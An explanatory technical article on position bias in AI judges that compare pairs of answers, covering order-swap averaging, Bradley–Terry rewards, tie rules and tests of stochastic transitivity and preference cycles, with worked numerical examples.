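# Transitivity and Cycle Tests on AI Judge Preferences Corrected for Position Bias

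## How AI judges label preferences and why answers are shown in both orders

An AI judge is a language model that reads two answers to the same prompt and labels one as better. Developers use AI judges instead of human raters largely because the verdicts are cheap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gives costs of $0.31 to $7.28 per thousand judgments for five language models from 2026. Developers use the verdicts to rank competing systems or to train new ones.

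Many AI judges favour an answer because it appears first or second in the prompt, an effect called position bias. The usual remedy is the order swap, which shows the judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and combines the two results. The swap addresses one pair at a time, whereas transitivity tests check for consistency across pairs. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, no ranking of the three answers agrees with all of its preferences.

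### From a prompt to a verdict

The judge's prompt usually contains an instruction, the user's question and the two answers under neutral labels such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". Lukassen and colleagues instructed language models to judge answers on six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The models then wrote a short explanation ending in a verdict. Some prompts also allow ties.

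A written verdict shows which answer the judge prefers but not how strongly, so experimenters can use token probabilities to measure the strength of the preference. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Experimenters can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict is due and rescale them to sum to one. If "A" has probability 0.60 and "B" has 0.20, the judge's preference for A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This works best when the judge gives its verdict before any explanation. After a long explanation, the probabilities mostly reflect the conclusion the explanation has already reached, so experimenters can instead run the judge several times and count how often it picks each answer.

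Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass, without generating text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them alongside seven ordinary language models.

### From verdicts to rewards

Public leaderboards turn pairwise verdicts into one number per system, typically a win rate or an Elo score, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, note. Elo is the rating system of chess, where the expected result of a game depends on the difference between two players' ratings. The Bradley–Terry model applies the same idea to answers. It gives each answer i a reward r(i) and sets

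P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in rewards into a probability between 0 and 1, with a difference of zero giving one half. Suppose answer A has reward 1.5 and answer B has reward 0.5. The difference is 1, so A beats B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and B beats A with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference matters.

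A reward model learns such numbers from labelled pairs. It is typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. For each pair, the training procedure computes both scores, passes their difference through σ and adjusts the model to make the labelled winner more probable, usually by minimising the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). With the rewards above, a label in favour of A gives a loss of about 0.31 and a label in favour of B about 1.31, so a label for B pushes the two scores together much more strongly than a label for A pushes them apart. With a graded label p, the loss is a weighted mixture of the two cases and is smallest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals p. Developers then train another language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so errors in the labels can affect how that language model behaves.

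A reward model typically scores each answer separately, without information about which one was shown first. If the order was random, position bias therefore acts as noise in the model's training labels, making some of them wrong for no reason visible in the answers. The bias does more damage when order is correlated with something else. For example, if one system's answers always come first, a judge that favours the first position will make that system look better than it is.

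*DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) tested the effect of display order on real data. It took five order-sensitive judges and fitted a shared Bradley–Terry ranking that ignored display order. When only 5% of the comparisons were swapped from a fixed order, the ranking predicted held-out human choices markedly worse than with balanced orders. Randomizing the order would prevent this bias across many comparisons, but each label would still depend on which order was drawn, and a transitivity test uses the individual labels.

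### How large position bias is

In recent measurements, some AI judges show almost no position bias, while others pick the second answer nearly every time. This variation comes partly from the judges and partly from how researchers measure the bias.

The simplest measure of position bias is the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places. But a judge may also change its verdict when given the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice, subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat, and called the remainder the excess. On 439 questions from public preference datasets, the excess was at most 6 percentage points for the five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. The correction matters for the newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed about 9% of its verdicts on the repeat,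 so its raw flip rate would have overstated its position bias.

All eight typed decision models showed position bias in the same test, with an excess of up to 24, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore order. One of them, Perplexity Decider, is built on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed almost no position bias as an ordinary judge. Lukassen and colleagues could not tell whether the bias in Perplexity Decider comes from the fine-tuning, the lack of an explanation or the way the verdict is read.

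Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects in one recent language model. Their judges compared machine-written summaries of the same news article, in both orders and at temperature zero, a setting that suppresses random variation. The table counts the pairs for which the two orders gave different results. The last column gives the paper's estimate of each judge's position effect, where a negative number means a tendency to favour the second answer.

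| Judge | Pairs with a mismatch | First place won both times | Second place won both times | Other mismatches | Estimated position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 |

Zhang and colleagues do not state the total behind these counts. Their main experiment used 1,000 pairs, and if the table covers the same pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second on 79% of them. Ignoring ties, the estimates from their model imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 76%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 55%. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash estimate is compatible with no bias.

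The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset, since Cai and colleagues also count that model among their order-sensitive judges. Its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, stayed within the 6 in 100 that Lukassen and colleagues measured. The newer version may be better, but the material also differs. Summaries of one article can be close in quality, and swapping the order can most easily change a judge's preference when the quality is close.

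Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports the most reassuring results. He gave five judges pairs of identical answers, allowed ties, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second position from the share for the first. The difference was 0.04 or less for every judge, and he calls position bias negligible. That conclusion is too broad, because a judge can recognise identical answers and declare a tie, which reveals little about how it compares different answers of similar quality. Soumik distinguishes this bias from position sensitivity, the tendency to reverse a verdict when the order changes. With reversals counted as ties, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons on ordinary pairs ended in ties. The share fell to 12.5% when the prompt also required step-by-step reasoning and a scoring rubric, a drop he attributes to fewer reversals.

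### Three ways of combining two orders

After the judge has compared a pair of answers in both orders, the experimenter has two results and needs one label. For example, a judge might give answer A a preference of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. If each result is treated as a verdict, A wins in the first order and B wins in the second.

Averaging the two probabilities gives a swap-averaged preference of (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65, which mildly favors A. Because each answer appears once in each position, the result doesn't depend on which one the experimenter lists first. Averaging also preserves the strength of a preference. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 average to 0.75, while two plain verdicts would record an outright win for A. For the typical typed decision model, Lukassen and colleagues found that on roughly a fifth of prompts, a cue such as position moved the probability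 by more than 0.10 without changing the winner. Asking in both orders doubled the number of queries, and averaging changed the accuracy of these models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

**Calling a disagreement a tie** requires only written verdicts. If the same answer wins in both orders, it is labeled the winner. Otherwise the label is a tie, as in the 0.90 and 0.40 example. With one written verdict per order, this rule gives the same result as averaging, since a win and a loss average to one half. The two rules can give different results when the judge supplies probabilities or answers several times in each order.

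Soumik measured how the tie rule affects agreement with reference labels. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences, agreement rose for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, agreement fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. GPT-4o fell the most, from 73.4% to 62.3%.

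Much of this contrast follows from the scoring. Soumik counts a tie as an error whenever the reference label has a winner. Every LLMBar item has a winner, so the tie rule can turn a correct verdict into an error but never the reverse. Human raters of MT-Bench answers do declare ties (357 of the 1,199 human labels that Cai and colleagues used), so a tie can be correct there. The losses on LLMBar show that the tie rule discards correct verdicts, not that a judge gets worse at comparing answers when it sees both orders.

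**Discarding the pair** is the strictest rule. Only pairs with the same winner in both orders enter the dataset, so the 0.90 and 0.40 example is excluded. The remaining labels are more dependable, but they are no longer a fair sample of all pairs because close comparisons are discarded most often. In most of the bias tests on typed decision models, which changed other features of the prompt as well as the order, Lukassen and colleagues found that 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Also, if A against B and B against C are kept but A against C is discarded, nobody can check whether the three verdicts are consistent.

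### Do the combined labels fit one reward?

These rules check each pair separately. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in both orders, so all three labels pass the swap check. No rewards for the three answers can reproduce these labels, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

Labels can also depart from the Bradley–Terry formula without forming a cycle. Cai and colleagues model a judge that follows the formula except for a constant bias towards one position, which is added to the reward difference in one order and subtracted in the other. They point out that the averaged probabilities of such a judge generally fit no single set of Bradley–Terry rewards. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and being shown first adds 2. A then beats B with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.95 when A comes first and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 when it comes second, which averages to 0.61.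 B beats C at the same rate. Given these two averages, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that A beats C with probability 0.71, but the actual average is 0.74. The averages still rank A above B and B above C, but their sizes don't fit the formula. A cycle is more serious because it leaves no consistent ranking to recover. So even after a careful order swap, any judge's labels on many pairs still need to be tested to see whether they could come from one reward per answer.

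## What averaging over both orders guarantees

For any judge, averaging over both orders guarantees antisymmetry, meaning that the preference for A over B and the preference for B over A sum to one. Antisymmetry does not guarantee that preferences across several pairs are consistent with one another. If the judge has a latent reward for each answer and position bias simply adds to the reward difference, the averages also cannot contain a cycle, although they still depart from the Bradley–Terry formula.

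### Antisymmetry without transitivity

Let f(i, j) be the probability that the judge picks answer i when i comes first and j second. In the reverse order, with j first, the judge picks i with probability 1 − f(j, i). The swap-averaged preference for i over j is the mean of the two:

p(i, j) = [f(i, j) + 1 − f(j, i)] / 2.

Exchanging i and j gives p(j, i) = [f(j, i) + 1 − f(i, j)] / 2. Adding this to p(i, j) cancels the f terms and leaves p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1. The proof does not depend on how the judge reaches its verdicts, so it holds even for a judge that answers at random. It also holds for judges that declare ties, if each tie counts as half a win.

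This equation constrains each pair separately. A judge without position bias could produce any table of preferences in which the two entries for each pair sum to one. Three answers with a winner for each pair allow eight patterns of winners. All eight are antisymmetric, but only six are rankings, and the other two are cycles. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) lists asymmetry and transitivity as separate criteria of consistency.

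A judge can also be transitive without being antisymmetric. One example is a judge that always picks the first answer shown. If the experimenter lists the answers as A, B, C and always shows the earlier one first, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. These labels are transitive, but they only reproduce the experimenter's list. If the experimenter draws the order at random for each pair, the eight possible patterns of wins are equally likely, and the same judge produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Averaging over both orders ties every pair at one half, which correctly shows that the judge has no preference among the answers.

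Real judges can come close to this extreme. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 judges on one dataset and found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the answer shown first in more than 99% of its judgments on pairs shown in both orders.

Some transitivity scores are therefore hard to interpret. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured transitivity and order-invariance separately in ten language models. Its transitivity test presents each pair once, in list order, and then checks random sets of five items for cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%, because its choices would match the list order. On summaries of news articles, Mistral-7B scored 95.1%, although it chose the same winner in both orders on only 59.9% of pairs. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, its transitivity fell to 64.7% while its order-invariance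 rose to 65.3%. The paper suggests that reasoning leads a model to apply different standards to different pairs. Weaker position bias could also have contributed to the fall, because list order would have determined fewer of the choices. These models are old, but the same test would overstate the transitivity of any judge with a strong enough position bias.

A judge with no position bias can still have cyclic preferences if it prefers the better answer when the difference in quality is large and the longer answer when it is small. Suppose answer A is the best and the shortest, B is slightly worse and longer, and C is slightly worse than B and the longest. Then B beats A on length, C beats B on length, and A beats C on quality. If each win has probability 0.8 in both orders, the averages are also 0.8, so averaging does not remove the cycle.

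### Why an additive position effect cannot leave a cycle

The effect of position is easier to follow in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half and positive when p is larger. This function is the inverse of the logistic function σ, so in the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds that i beats j equal the reward difference d = r(i) − r(j).

In the additive model that Cai and colleagues use, the log-odds of choosing i are d + b when i comes first and d − b when it comes second, where b is the judge's position effect. The averaged probability is

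m = [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)] / 2.

Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the second term equals 1 − σ(b − d), and so

m − 1/2 = [σ(b + d) − σ(b − d)] / 2.

The logistic function always increases, so the right-hand side is positive exactly when b + d > b − d, or equivalently when d > 0. The averaged preference therefore favours the answer with the higher reward, however strong the position bias. If A beats B and B beats C on average, then r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so A must also beat C.

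The argument treats each pair separately, so it allows b to differ from pair to pair. A judge's position effect is rarely constant. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes position bias as dependent on the task and strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second summary in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated its position effect on answers to factual questions to be close to zero, at +0.05 in favour of the first answer.

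Averaging over both orders can also remove a cycle that position bias has created. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 0, 0.6 and 1.2, b is 1, and the experimenter always shows each pair in alphabetical order. A beats B with log-odds −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, and B beats C by the same margin. For A against C the log-odds are −1.2 + 1 = −0.2, so C beats A and the labels form a cycle. After averaging, B beats A and C beats B with probability 0.62 each, and C beats A with probability 0.73, which restores the correct ranking of C above B above A.

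This example also shows that a position effect can create a cycle by itself, even when the display order is fixed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models' choices remain intransitive within fixed prompt and presentation-order conditions, and concludes that order effects do not explain the intransitivity. Fixing the order rules out inconsistencies that come from mixing orders, but it leaves the position effect in every label, so it cannot rule out that effect as the cause. Averaging over both orders is a better control, provided the additive assumption holds.

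For a single pair, the additive assumption fits any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because they can be written as σ(d + b) and σ(d − b), where d is half the sum of their log-odds and b is half the difference. The assumption restricts the probabilities only across pairs, where every d must be the difference between two rewards. A cycle in the exact averages therefore shows that the judge has no such rewards or that its position bias is not additive. In estimated averages, a cycle can also come from sampling noise.

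The guarantee can still hold when position effects vary between answers. If detailed answers gain more from coming first than brief ones do, the averages still give a ranking, but it may be the wrong one because it orders answers by reward plus half of their first-place bonus. A cycle becomes possible when the bonus also depends on the opponent. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the usual position effect is 1, and C gains an extra 1 only when it comes before A. This could happen if C's opening makes a claim that leads the judge to distrust A. After averaging, A beats B with probability 0.54, B beats C with probability 0.54, and C beats A with probability 0.51, which is a cycle even though the judge has a consistent reward for each answer.

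### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Averaging probabilities changes the size of the preferences even when position bias is additive and constant, as in the earlier example with a position effect of b = 2. The table extends that example to larger reward differences.

| Reward difference d | Probability without position bias | Averaged probability | Log-odds of the averaged probability | Average of the two log-odds |
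|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.83 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.74 | 4 |

If the averaged probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling the reward difference would double the log-odds from 0.45 to 0.90, but they rise to 1.05. Cai and colleagues prove that such a mismatch occurs for almost any rewards when b is not zero and the judge compares at least three answers with one another.

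Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the problem, because (d + b) and (d − b) average to d. With d = 1 and b = 2, the two log-odds are 3 and −1, which average to 1. Half the difference between them is the position effect, 2. Averaging the log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds from the two orders.

The choice between averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities matters when testing whether a judge fits one reward per answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C should equal those of A over C. Averaged log-odds pass this check whenever the additive model is correct. Averaged probabilities fail it in the table's example, since 0.45 + 0.45 is not 1.05, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the judge has no latent reward. Both methods always give the same winner for each pair, so a test for cycles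 alone gives the same result with either.

The sizes of the averaged preferences are even less reliable when b varies between pairs. Suppose the reward differences between A and B and between B and C are both 1, and neither pair has a position effect, so A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.73 each. If the position effect for A against C is 4, the averaged preference for A over C is only 0.56, although the reward difference is 2. The averaged preferences still rank A above B and B above C, but position bias alone makes them violate stricter forms of transitivity, which also compare the sizes of preferences.

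The compression is strongest for answers of similar quality. *OSCAR* gives a formula for it, based on how strongly a judge responds to small differences in reward. Let D be the share of times the judge picks the first of two equally good answers, minus the share of times it picks the second. For answers close in quality, averaging multiplies this response by approximately 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so averaging leaves about 36% of its response.

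In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues tested the formula on real judgments. They estimated position effects on one set of prompts, then used them to predict how much a judge's fitted response would shrink on other prompts if the model ignored position. Across the 15 judges with usable estimates, predicted and observed log shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99. After swap-averaging, the median judge kept 93% of the response estimated by a model that included position, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%. An analyst who interprets a weak response as unreliability may therefore discard a judge that can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

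Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on summaries. If ties are ignored, the same formula applied to their estimates implies that averaging would preserve about 99% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's response near equal quality, 73% of GPT-4o-mini's and 4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The averages for Claude Haiku 4.5 would still fall on the correct side of one half if the additive model held, but most would be so close to one half that telling a preference from a tie would require a very large number of repeated judgments.

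Averaging log-odds doesn't work when a judge picks the same answer in every trial, say ten out of ten, because the estimated probability is then 1 and the log-odds are infinite. Fitting the rewards and the position effect together, using the records from both orders, is more robust, and both Cai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do this. But their models assume a latent reward, so an experimenter who wants to test that assumption still needs to look at the individual pairs.

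Graded written verdicts allow a similar calculation without token probabilities. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts five possible verdicts into numbers from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). Suppose the verdict is +1 when an answer is in slot A, and +2, in favour of its opponent, when the answer is in slot B. Half the difference, (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5, is the preference for the answer, and half the sum, (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5, is the bias towards slot A.

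The calculation treats the steps between verdicts as equal, and it can go wrong near the ends of the scale. If the true preference and the true bias are both 1.5, the first verdict should be 3, but the scale stops at 2. The second verdict is 0, so the calculation estimates both the preference and the bias as 1. When the bias is very large, both verdicts reach the same end of the scale and a real preference becomes a tie. However, the limit on the scale cannot reverse a preference.

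### Length bias and the limits of judge data

Averaging over both orders does not remove a bias that affects an answer equally in either position. If a judge adds a fixed bonus for length, a long answer receives it whether it comes first or second. Xu and colleagues tested this with sets of 30 answers to a factual question. Each answer combined true and false statements, so its quality was known, and some answers also contained elaborate clauses that added no information. For five judges that favoured elaboration, ranking by wins recovered 61% of the five best answers on average, and so did taking a majority vote over both orders. Adjusting the scores for length raised the figure to 85%.

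Newer judges also have this problem. Lukassen and colleagues found that their language models from 2026 showed little position bias but were more biased towards verbose answers than the typed decision models were. But a claim that most people preferred one answer biased five of the eight typed models, and the name of a well-known model biased three.

Cycle tests also cannot detect a fixed bonus for length. If c is the bonus and x(i) is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, the judge in effect adds c·x(i) to each answer's reward r(i). The totals still rank the answers in a single order, so the judge passes every transitivity test while favouring long answers. A length effect can create a cycle only if it varies with which two answers are compared, as it does for the judge that uses length only when two answers are close in quality.

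Experimenters can estimate such a bonus from the comparisons and subtract it only if the bonus is identifiable, meaning that different values would lead to different choices. Xu and colleagues prove that a length bonus is not identifiable when every answer has its own unknown quality and one fixed length. A long answer with quality 1 and a bonus of 1 has the same total as a long answer with quality 2 and no bonus. Raising the quality of every long answer by some amount and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

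More data of the same kind does not help. Xu and colleagues measured how well their model fitted the verdicts at different values of the bonus, re-estimating the qualities each time. In all 48 sets of judgments, the fit was the same at every value, even when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold. Showing the judge a terse and a verbose version of the same content did help. If both versions have the same quality, the quality cancels in the comparison, and only the length and position effects remain. This assumes that the added words have no real value to the reader.

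Without such pairs, a statistical correction has to assume something about how length relates to quality. The correction Xu and colleagues studied assumes the two are unrelated. In the factual-question experiment this was true by design, and the correction helped. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries where longer ones tended to receive higher human scores, the share of the best summaries recovered fell from 52% to 43% with the same correction.

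A judge's preference for answers from its own model family raises a similar problem. In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues describe two model families, each with one judge and one candidate model, where both judges are indifferent between the candidates. This could happen because the candidates are equally good. It could also happen if the first candidate is better by 1, but the judge from its own family penalises it by 1 and the other judge favours its own family's candidate by 1. A judge from a third family could distinguish the two cases if it has no family bias towards either candidate.

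Position effects are easier to identify because the experimenter controls the order. Cai and colleagues show that a constant position effect is often identifiable even when each pair appears in only one order, provided the judge has a latent reward. It is not identifiable if, for example, the experimenter always shows systems A and B first and compares them only with systems C and D. If A and B win, they may be better or may just benefit from coming first. Under this model, showing even one of these pairs in both orders makes the effect identifiable.

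A test for cycles cannot assume a latent reward, so it needs both orders for every pair. Suppose the experimenter shows A before B, B before C and C before A, and the first answer wins each time with log-odds of 1. The judge could rate all three answers equal and favour the first position, or it could have no position bias and preferences that form a genuine cycle, and the verdicts fit both explanations equally well. If the experimenter then reverses each pair, position bias would make the other answer win each comparison, while a genuine cycle would leave the winners unchanged.

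## What a single latent reward requires of the labels

The claim that one latent reward explains a judge's preferences can mean three things, each putting a stricter condition on the labels than the last. The weakest version is that the answer with the higher reward wins each pair. A stronger version adds that the probability of winning depends only on the reward difference and grows with it. The strongest adds that this dependence follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

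Let p(AB) be the swap-averaged preference for A over B, so that p(BA) = 1 − p(AB), and assume for now that the experimenter knows these probabilities exactly. Suppose p(AB) = 0.9, p(BC) = 0.6 and p(AC) = 0.7. These preferences rank A first, B second and C third, but no Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce all three probabilities.

### Rewards that give the right winners

A reward gives the right winners if r(i) > r(j) whenever p(ij) is above one half. Such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle, because the experimenter can then rank the answers from best to worst and assign rewards in that order. In the example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 work. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 also work, since only their order matters.

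The standard form of this condition is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires p(AC) to be at least one half whenever p(AB) and p(BC) both are. When no pair is tied, this is the same as having no majority cycle of any length, because any cycle of more than three items contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Then A, B and C form a cycle of three if C beats A, and A, C and D form one if A beats C.

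Exact ties break this equivalence. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives a case in which answer A ties with both B and C, but B beats C with probability 0.7. The ranking B, A, C correctly puts B above C, the only pair with a winner. But weak stochastic transitivity fails, because C does at least as well as A, A does at least as well as B, and C still loses to B. The condition treats each tie as a sign of equal rewards, which is strict for labels that come from the tie rule, where a tie may only mean that the verdicts in the two orders differed.

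A judge that chose winners at random would pass the transitivity test 75% of the time with three answers, 12% with five, and about 0.25% with seven.

### Probabilities that depend on reward differences

The stronger claim is that p(ij) = F(r(i) − r(j)), where F is the same increasing function for all pairs and F(x) + F(−x) = 1. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) calls these linear models. They include the Bradley–Terry model, where F is the logistic function, and Thurstone's 1927 model, where F is the normal cumulative distribution function.

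Every model of this kind satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which Marschak and Davidson (1957), in *Experimental Tests of Stochastic Decision Theory*, were among the first to study. If r(A) ≥ r(B) ≥ r(C), the reward difference between A and C is at least as large as the other two, so p(AC) must be at least as large as both p(AB) and p(BC). In the example, p(AC) would have to be at least 0.9, but it is only 0.7, so no rewards and no function F can produce these probabilities.

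A position effect can cause this kind of failure if it varies between pairs, as in the earlier triple of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.56, but not if it is constant. If a judge has a latent reward and the same additive position effect for every pair, its swap-averaged preference is an increasing function of the reward difference alone. That function is a valid F, although it is not logistic.

Strong stochastic transitivity is necessary for a single F but not sufficient. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show this with four cars in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*. Buyers choose car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, so the reward difference between cars 1 and 2 must be larger than that between cars 3 and 4. Adding the difference between cars 2 and 3 to both sides shows that cars 1 and 3 must be further apart than cars 2 and 4.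 But buyers choose car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 over car 4 every time, which would require the opposite.

This pattern can arise if buyers always choose the more economical car when the gap in fuel economy is large, and otherwise decide on comfort. An AI judge could do the same by choosing the more accurate answer when the gap in accuracy is large, and otherwise deciding on style. Such a judge never produces a cycle as long as the more accurate answers are also better written. The judge in the earlier example produced a cycle because it preferred longer answers, and the longer answers were worse.

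More data would not remove the error in a model of this kind. Shah and colleagues prove that, with four or more items, some probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but lie at least a fixed average distance from every model with a single F.

A single F exists exactly when there are rewards for which r(i) − r(j) is greater than r(k) − r(l) whenever p(ij) is greater than p(kl), and equal whenever the two probabilities are equal. These conditions are linear inequalities and equations, so a computer can check whether any rewards satisfy them. If some do, F maps each reward difference to its probability.

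Strong stochastic transitivity alone corresponds to a looser model, which Si calls simple scalability. Each answer still has one number, and the probability of choosing an answer rises with its own number and falls with its opponent's, but that probability does not have to depend only on the difference between the two. This model may be more realistic for people. Shah and colleagues cite a 1997 study of human decisions in which Ballinger and Wilcox rejected every specific function they tried but found that strong stochastic transitivity usually held.

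### When some pairs are harder to compare

A judge can fail strong stochastic transitivity and still have a latent reward if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Two answers that are identical except for one factual error are easy to compare. A short table and a long essay may be much harder, even if one of them is clearly more useful. To allow for this, a model can divide each reward difference by a difficulty c(ij):

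p(ij) = F((r(i) − r(j)) / c(ij)).

In the example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and a logistic F give the right probabilities if the difficulty is 0.46 for A against B, 2.47 for B against C, and 2.36 for A against C. The reward difference is then 1 both between A and B and between B and C, although the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. A developer would be wrong to read 0.9 as a large difference in quality.

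Si notes that this model is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity if the difficulties can be any positive numbers. It is equivalent to moderate stochastic transitivity if the difficulties behave like distances, meaning that the difficulty of one pair in a triple never exceeds the sum of the other two. This intermediate condition requires p(AC) to be greater than the smaller of p(AB) and p(BC), unless all three are equal. The example meets it because 0.7 is greater than 0.6.

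### The product rule

The Bradley–Terry model goes further and determines p(AC) from p(AB) and p(BC). The odds of A over B are p(AB) / p(BA), which is 9 in the example, and the odds of B over C are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Under the model these odds multiply, so the odds of A over C must be 13.5, a probability of about 0.93. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) gives the same result as a formula in the probabilities. The Thurstone model would require 0.94. The choice between the two models hardly matters here, because the actual value of 0.7 is far below both.

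Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. The log-odds of A over C should be 2.20 + 0.41, or about 2.6, and they are 0.85. Spearing and colleagues use this gap, here about −1.8, as their measure of intransitivity. The condition can also be written as a product rule:

p(AB) p(BC) p(CA) = p(BA) p(CB) p(AC).

If a judge compares each pair once and the three outcomes are independent, the left side is the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model can produce cycles by chance, but both directions are equally likely. In the example the two probabilities are 0.162 and 0.028, so one cycle is almost six times as likely as the other.

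If no probability is 0 or 1, the product rule for every triple is also sufficient. We can give any answer K a reward of zero and every other answer i a reward r(i) equal to its log-odds against K. The product rule for i, j and K then makes the log-odds of i over j equal to r(i) − r(j), so log-odds add along any path of comparisons. Only the triples that contain K need checking, so n answers give (n − 1)(n − 2) / 2 separate conditions, which is one for three answers and 36 for ten.

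No finite rewards fit a judge that always prefers A to B. Cattelan describes the same problem in sport, where a player who wins every match gets an infinite estimate.

Real preferences can come close to the product rule. Cattelan's review includes data from students in Vienna who chose between pairs of universities for a semester abroad. With each "no preference" counted as half a choice, 65.7% chose London over Paris and 64.6% chose Paris over Milan. From these figures, the rule predicts 77.8% for London over Milan, and the actual figure was 77.2%. One triple in the same data fails even moderate stochastic transitivity. St. Gallen beat Barcelona with 51.7% and Barcelona beat Milan with 54.6%, but St. Gallen beat Milan with only 50.8%. With 303 students per pair, chance typically moves such percentages by about three points, so this failure may be sampling noise.

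Authors use "transitive" for different conditions. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) proves that choice probabilities have a logistic form like that of Bradley–Terry if and only if they are transitive in its sense, which is much stricter than the absence of cycles. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, estimated that more than 70% of triples of players in the video game StarCraft II violate stochastic transitivity. They use the strong condition, so a triple can count as a violation even if the three players have a clear ranking. An AI judge's rate of intransitivity is also hard to interpret without knowing which condition was tested.

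### Mixtures of orderings

A judge may also lack a single reward because its standards change from one run to the next. It might focus on accuracy in one explanation and on brevity in another. A mixture of orderings describes such a judge with a probability distribution over complete rankings. For each choice, the judge draws one ranking and picks the answer that ranks higher, so p(AB) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. The idea goes back to *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959).

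Random utility models describe the same behaviour with numbers. The judge draws a random reward for every answer, with no ties, and picks the answer with the higher reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, each reward is a fixed number plus independent noise from a particular distribution. In general, the rewards can depend on one another in any way.

A mixture of orderings cannot produce every set of probabilities. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". Averaging over the rankings gives the triangle inequality:

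p(AB) + p(BC) + p(CA) ≤ 2.

The same limit applies to the reverse cycle. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that, for up to five answers, probabilities that satisfy these inequalities for every triple always come from some mixture. With six or more answers, the probabilities must meet further conditions.

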